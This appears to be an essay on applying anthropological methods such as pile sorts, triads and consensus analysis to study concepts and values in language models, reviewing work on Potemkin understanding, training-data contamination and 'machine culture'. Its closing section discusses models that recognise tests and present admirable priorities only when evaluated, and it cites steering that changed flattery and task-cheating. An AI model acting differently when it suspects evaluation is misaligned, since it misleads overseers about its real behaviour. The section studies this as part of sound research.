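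This result fits the blog post's suggestion that people are less consistent about abstract things. But it doesn't repeat the earlier test, because stating what separates two emotions is quite different from rating how similar two tools are. The models may also have learned the answers to both parts from psychology textbooks, since the 17 questions come word for word from a well-known 1985 study. A model that knows the theory behind them could use it to rate the scenarios and to explain the differences.

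*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of requests to write an example and 40% of requests to edit one. In the study's main illustration, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then recognized that its lines didn't rhyme.

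The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. The reported error rate is 55% because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 100%.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that tests for people can be short because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question reveals the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, its answer to that question doesn't establish whether it understands them. Pile sorts depend on a similar assumption. When an informant puts honesty and loyalty in the same pile, a researcher expects the informant to treat them alike elsewhere, because people usually treat things they group together alike.

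The argument may overestimate people. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but would miss it in a Reddit post, one of the things the models had to classify. People who had given correct definitions would be a better baseline than perfect performance. The gap between defining a concept and applying it may also be much smaller in newer models.

No published study seems to have used free listing, pile sorting, triads and consensus analysis in sequence on one model. Suresh and colleagues came closest, but they supplied the 30 concepts themselves and used neither pile sorts nor consensus analysis. Pothugunta and Lalor used only consensus analysis. A researcher could feasibly run the full sequence by collecting a few hundred free lists of virtues, having the model sort the 20 most salient ones in shuffled order, and then asking all 1,140 triads in three orders, which takes 3,420 prompts.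 Repeating these steps with several wordings would allow consensus analysis, with each wording treated as an informant.

Such a study would need to account for noise before it compared the maps. Suppose the similarity matrices from two runs of the sorting task correlate at 0.6, and those from two runs of the triad task correlate at 0.9. Even if both tasks measure exactly the same structure, their results should correlate at only about √(0.6 × 0.9), or 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.65, which might look mediocre, would then be strong evidence for a common structure.

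### Published answers in the training data

Suresh and colleagues took their human feature lists from norms published in 2008, so GPT-3 may have read them in training. Questionnaires have the same problem. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four of them, including a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The models tried to recall each item from its number, fill in a missing keyword, and choose answers that would produce a given score. The results for the largest and smallest versions of GPT-5 are particularly interesting:

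| | All 21 models | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the recalled item to the real one | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32, for a short definition of the trait |
| Missing keywords filled in correctly | 39% | 79% | 34% | – |
| Average distance from the target score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17, for random answers |

GPT-5 clearly remembered much of the questionnaire's wording, but the average model's attempt to recall an item was no closer to the real item than a definition of the trait being measured. GPT-5 nano remembered far less than GPT-5 but was just as good at producing a target score, so this skill doesn't seem to require memorizing the questionnaire. A person who has never seen a personality test can also guess that agreeing with "I am talkative" makes them look extraverted.

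For the same reason, the models' score of 0.94 out of 1 for naming the trait behind each item is weak evidence of memorization. Han and colleagues also leave open whether knowing a questionnaire changes a model's normal answers to it. A researcher could write new items for the same values and check whether the model's scores or its map of the values change.

Tests with new material have produced encouraging results in one domain. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) asked people and models whether someone in a story had broken a rule, when the rule's wording and purpose could point to different answers. The models' judgments followed people's even in newly written stories that could not have been in the training data. Both people and models relied slightly less on the rule's literal text in the new stories.

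The study also suggests a test for copied results. Some conditions, such as a time limit, affect people in an experiment but can't affect a model. If a model's judgments change when the prompt mentions a time limit, the model may be imitating published findings about people. A model that is applying a concept should give the same judgments with or without the mention.

New stories rule out memorized answers, but the model still learned about rules from human writing. It may also have found structure that is in the domain itself. Boster points out that evolution gives living things features that occur together. Birds have feathers, beaks and wings, so anyone who knows much about animals is likely to group them together. If people and a model agree about reptiles, their agreement may therefore reveal more about reptiles than about the people or the model. Soils vary gradually in texture and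 color, and the K'ekchi Maya farmers Boster worked with divided them mainly into good earth and bad earth. Domains with fewer natural boundaries, such as emotions and virtues, are better places to look for structure that comes from the model.

### A record of culture or a culture of its own

Some researchers think the main reason to study models is that they retell what people have written. Buttrick (2024), in *Studying large language models as compression algorithms for human culture*, proposes using models to study the relations between concepts in their training data. On this view, a model's pile sort of virtues is interesting because it summarizes how millions of writers have used the words.

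Neuman and Coleman (2026), in *The Third Ambition*, call a model a "condensate" of human symbolic behavior. They distinguish the condensate, which nobody can observe directly, from its outputs, which they compare to the answers in interviews and surveys. They acknowledge that online text overrepresents Western and English-language sources, and that fine-tuning can hide or distort what a model learned from that text. They therefore suggest using models that have had instruction tuning but not the later training on people's preferences.

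That precaution may matter less for a domain's structure than for individual answers. The study of emotions examined six versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from different stages of training. Variation within each emotion was already low after the first stage. The emotions moved further apart during a middle stage that included a lot of reasoning material. Later training made the model more decisive in its answers but hardly changed the distances between emotions. The study covered only one small model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

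A model's output can also differ from its training data. Pilati, Munk and Venturini (2024), in *Generative AI for Social Research*, report that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced wedding pictures that differed from those in its training data and were less diverse. Researchers who treated them as a summary of that data would have got weddings wrong. Pilati and colleagues therefore recommend studying models on their own terms as well as comparing them with human groups.

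In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose that models have a "Machine Culture". They gave eight tasks in English and Chinese to an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, ERNIE 4.5, but used separate image models for the two drawing tasks. One task used triads such as seagull, sky and dog. In earlier research, East Asians were more likely to pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans with the dog.

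The differences between the models often didn't match those between people. In the triads, the contrast between the American and the Chinese model was the reverse of the human one, and the language of the prompt made no significant difference. According to the study's summary, the difference between models matched the human pattern in 7 of 18 comparisons, and the difference between prompt languages matched it in 8.

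These results are a good reason not to treat GPT-4o as an American informant. They are weaker evidence about country of origin in general, because the study compared only one text model from each country. The remaining pattern also isn't obviously a culture. Hu and colleagues list instability under different prompts as one of its defining features, but a pattern that changes unpredictably with the prompt doesn't satisfy the first premise.

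*Cultura Ignota* (2026) presents stronger evidence that models differ from every human group they have been compared with. The study asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini to rate words by how good, powerful and lively the things they name are. These three dimensions apply across human cultures, but cultures rate individual words differently. The models' ratings differed from those of people in North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. However, the human ratings date from 1980 to 2015 and the models' from 2026, so some of the difference may reflect changes in people's views.

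A model's answers could also look alien because they blend human cultures. Suppose people in one country rate the goodness of silence at +2 and ambition at −1, while people in another rate silence at −1 and ambition at +2. A model that averages the two countries' ratings will give both concepts +0.5, so its answers match neither country even though they derive entirely from human ratings.

Researchers could test whether a blend of known human cultures explains a model's ratings. They would find the weighted average of the cultures' ratings that best fits the model's ratings for half of the words, then use it to predict the model's ratings for the other half. They would repeat this for each human culture, using a weighted average of the others. If the predictions are much worse for the model than for a typical human culture, a blend is a poor explanation. If they are equally good, the model's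 ratings can be explained without assuming it has a culture of its own.

A concept learned from others can still be the learner's own. Goodenough defined culture as what people have to learn in order to behave acceptably in their society, so a test that excluded everything learned would exclude human concepts too. It is more useful to distinguish describing a structure from using it. An anthropologist who has spent years on Chuuk may sort the local kin terms exactly as the islanders do but follow different rules with their own relatives at home.

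### What the structure would have to predict

To support the fourth premise, a map has to predict what the model itself does in a task that doesn't ask about similarity. Structures derived from triad answers predicted new triad answers for both GPT-3 and people, but this doesn't settle whether a model uses the same structure in other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that similarities in Llama 3's hidden states predicted human ratings for 52 category-feature combinations. This is evidence that the hidden states contain human-like information, but it isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

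Reasoning about new facts would be a suitable task. Suppose a model's pile sorts and triads both put trout close to salmon and far from tuna. A researcher tells the model that salmon have started carrying a fictional parasite and asks it to advise a fish market. If this map reflects how the model reasons about fish, the model should warn more strongly about trout than about tuna. The researcher would repeat this with many fish and fictional facts, and check whether the model's map predicts its warnings better than a map from FastText or another model does.

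The way a model groups fish can also depend on the type of fact it is given. A parasite may spread among related species, but a new tax may apply to all fish caught at sea. If the model groups fish by relatedness when advising on the parasite and by where they are caught when advising on the tax, it has at least two ways of organizing them, and a single map is too simple. People do this too, so it wouldn't be evidence against the model having concepts.

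Successful predictions don't show that the structure causes the behavior. The study of emotions cites research in which steering a model's internal representations of emotions changed how much it flattered users or cheated on tasks. But those interventions used directions found in hidden states, so they don't show that a map built from the model's answers describes the same representations.

A researcher could test whether a model's sorting and its advice depend on the same concept by changing that concept through training. If the model puts punctuality in a pile called "reliability", the researcher could train one copy on a few thousand stories in which punctual people break their promises, with no sorting tasks or statements about what words mean, and a second copy on similar stories about something unrelated. If only the first copy stops putting punctuality in the pile, and it also stops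 treating punctual job applicants as more trustworthy, the sorting and the advice probably depend on something they share. If only the sorting or only the advice changes, the pile is a poor guide to the advice.

### When a model suspects a test

Patterned answers are harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Han and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o recognized an item from a short personality questionnaire and named the trait it measures. As noted earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

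A model that recognizes a questionnaire, a Q-sort and a set of triads as tests of its values could still answer consistently by presenting the same admirable priorities in all three. Its answers would be stable and agree across tasks, so the first two premises would hold, but the structure would describe only how the model behaves when tested. Different priorities would appear only in situations that the model doesn't recognize as tests.

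Uniformly pleasant answers don't prove that a model suspects it is being tested. Hu and colleagues found that answers to some questions about emotions were extremely positive and didn't vary at all, which they attribute to training that rewards a "helpful assistant" persona. A model trained this way might give the same answers whether or not it noticed the test.

Researchers can look for an effect of suspicion by hiding the triads in ordinary work. For example, a researcher could ask a model to tidy up the tags in a database of job references, and to decide whether "punctual" belongs under the same heading as "honest" or as "energetic". The choices could differ from those in an open triad test just because job references are a special context, so the researcher would also need a comparison, such as triads about fish, given both openly and as tags in a fishmonger's database. If disguising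 the task changes the map of virtues much more than the map of fish, suspicion becomes a more plausible explanation, because a model has little reason to try to make a good impression when it classifies fish.
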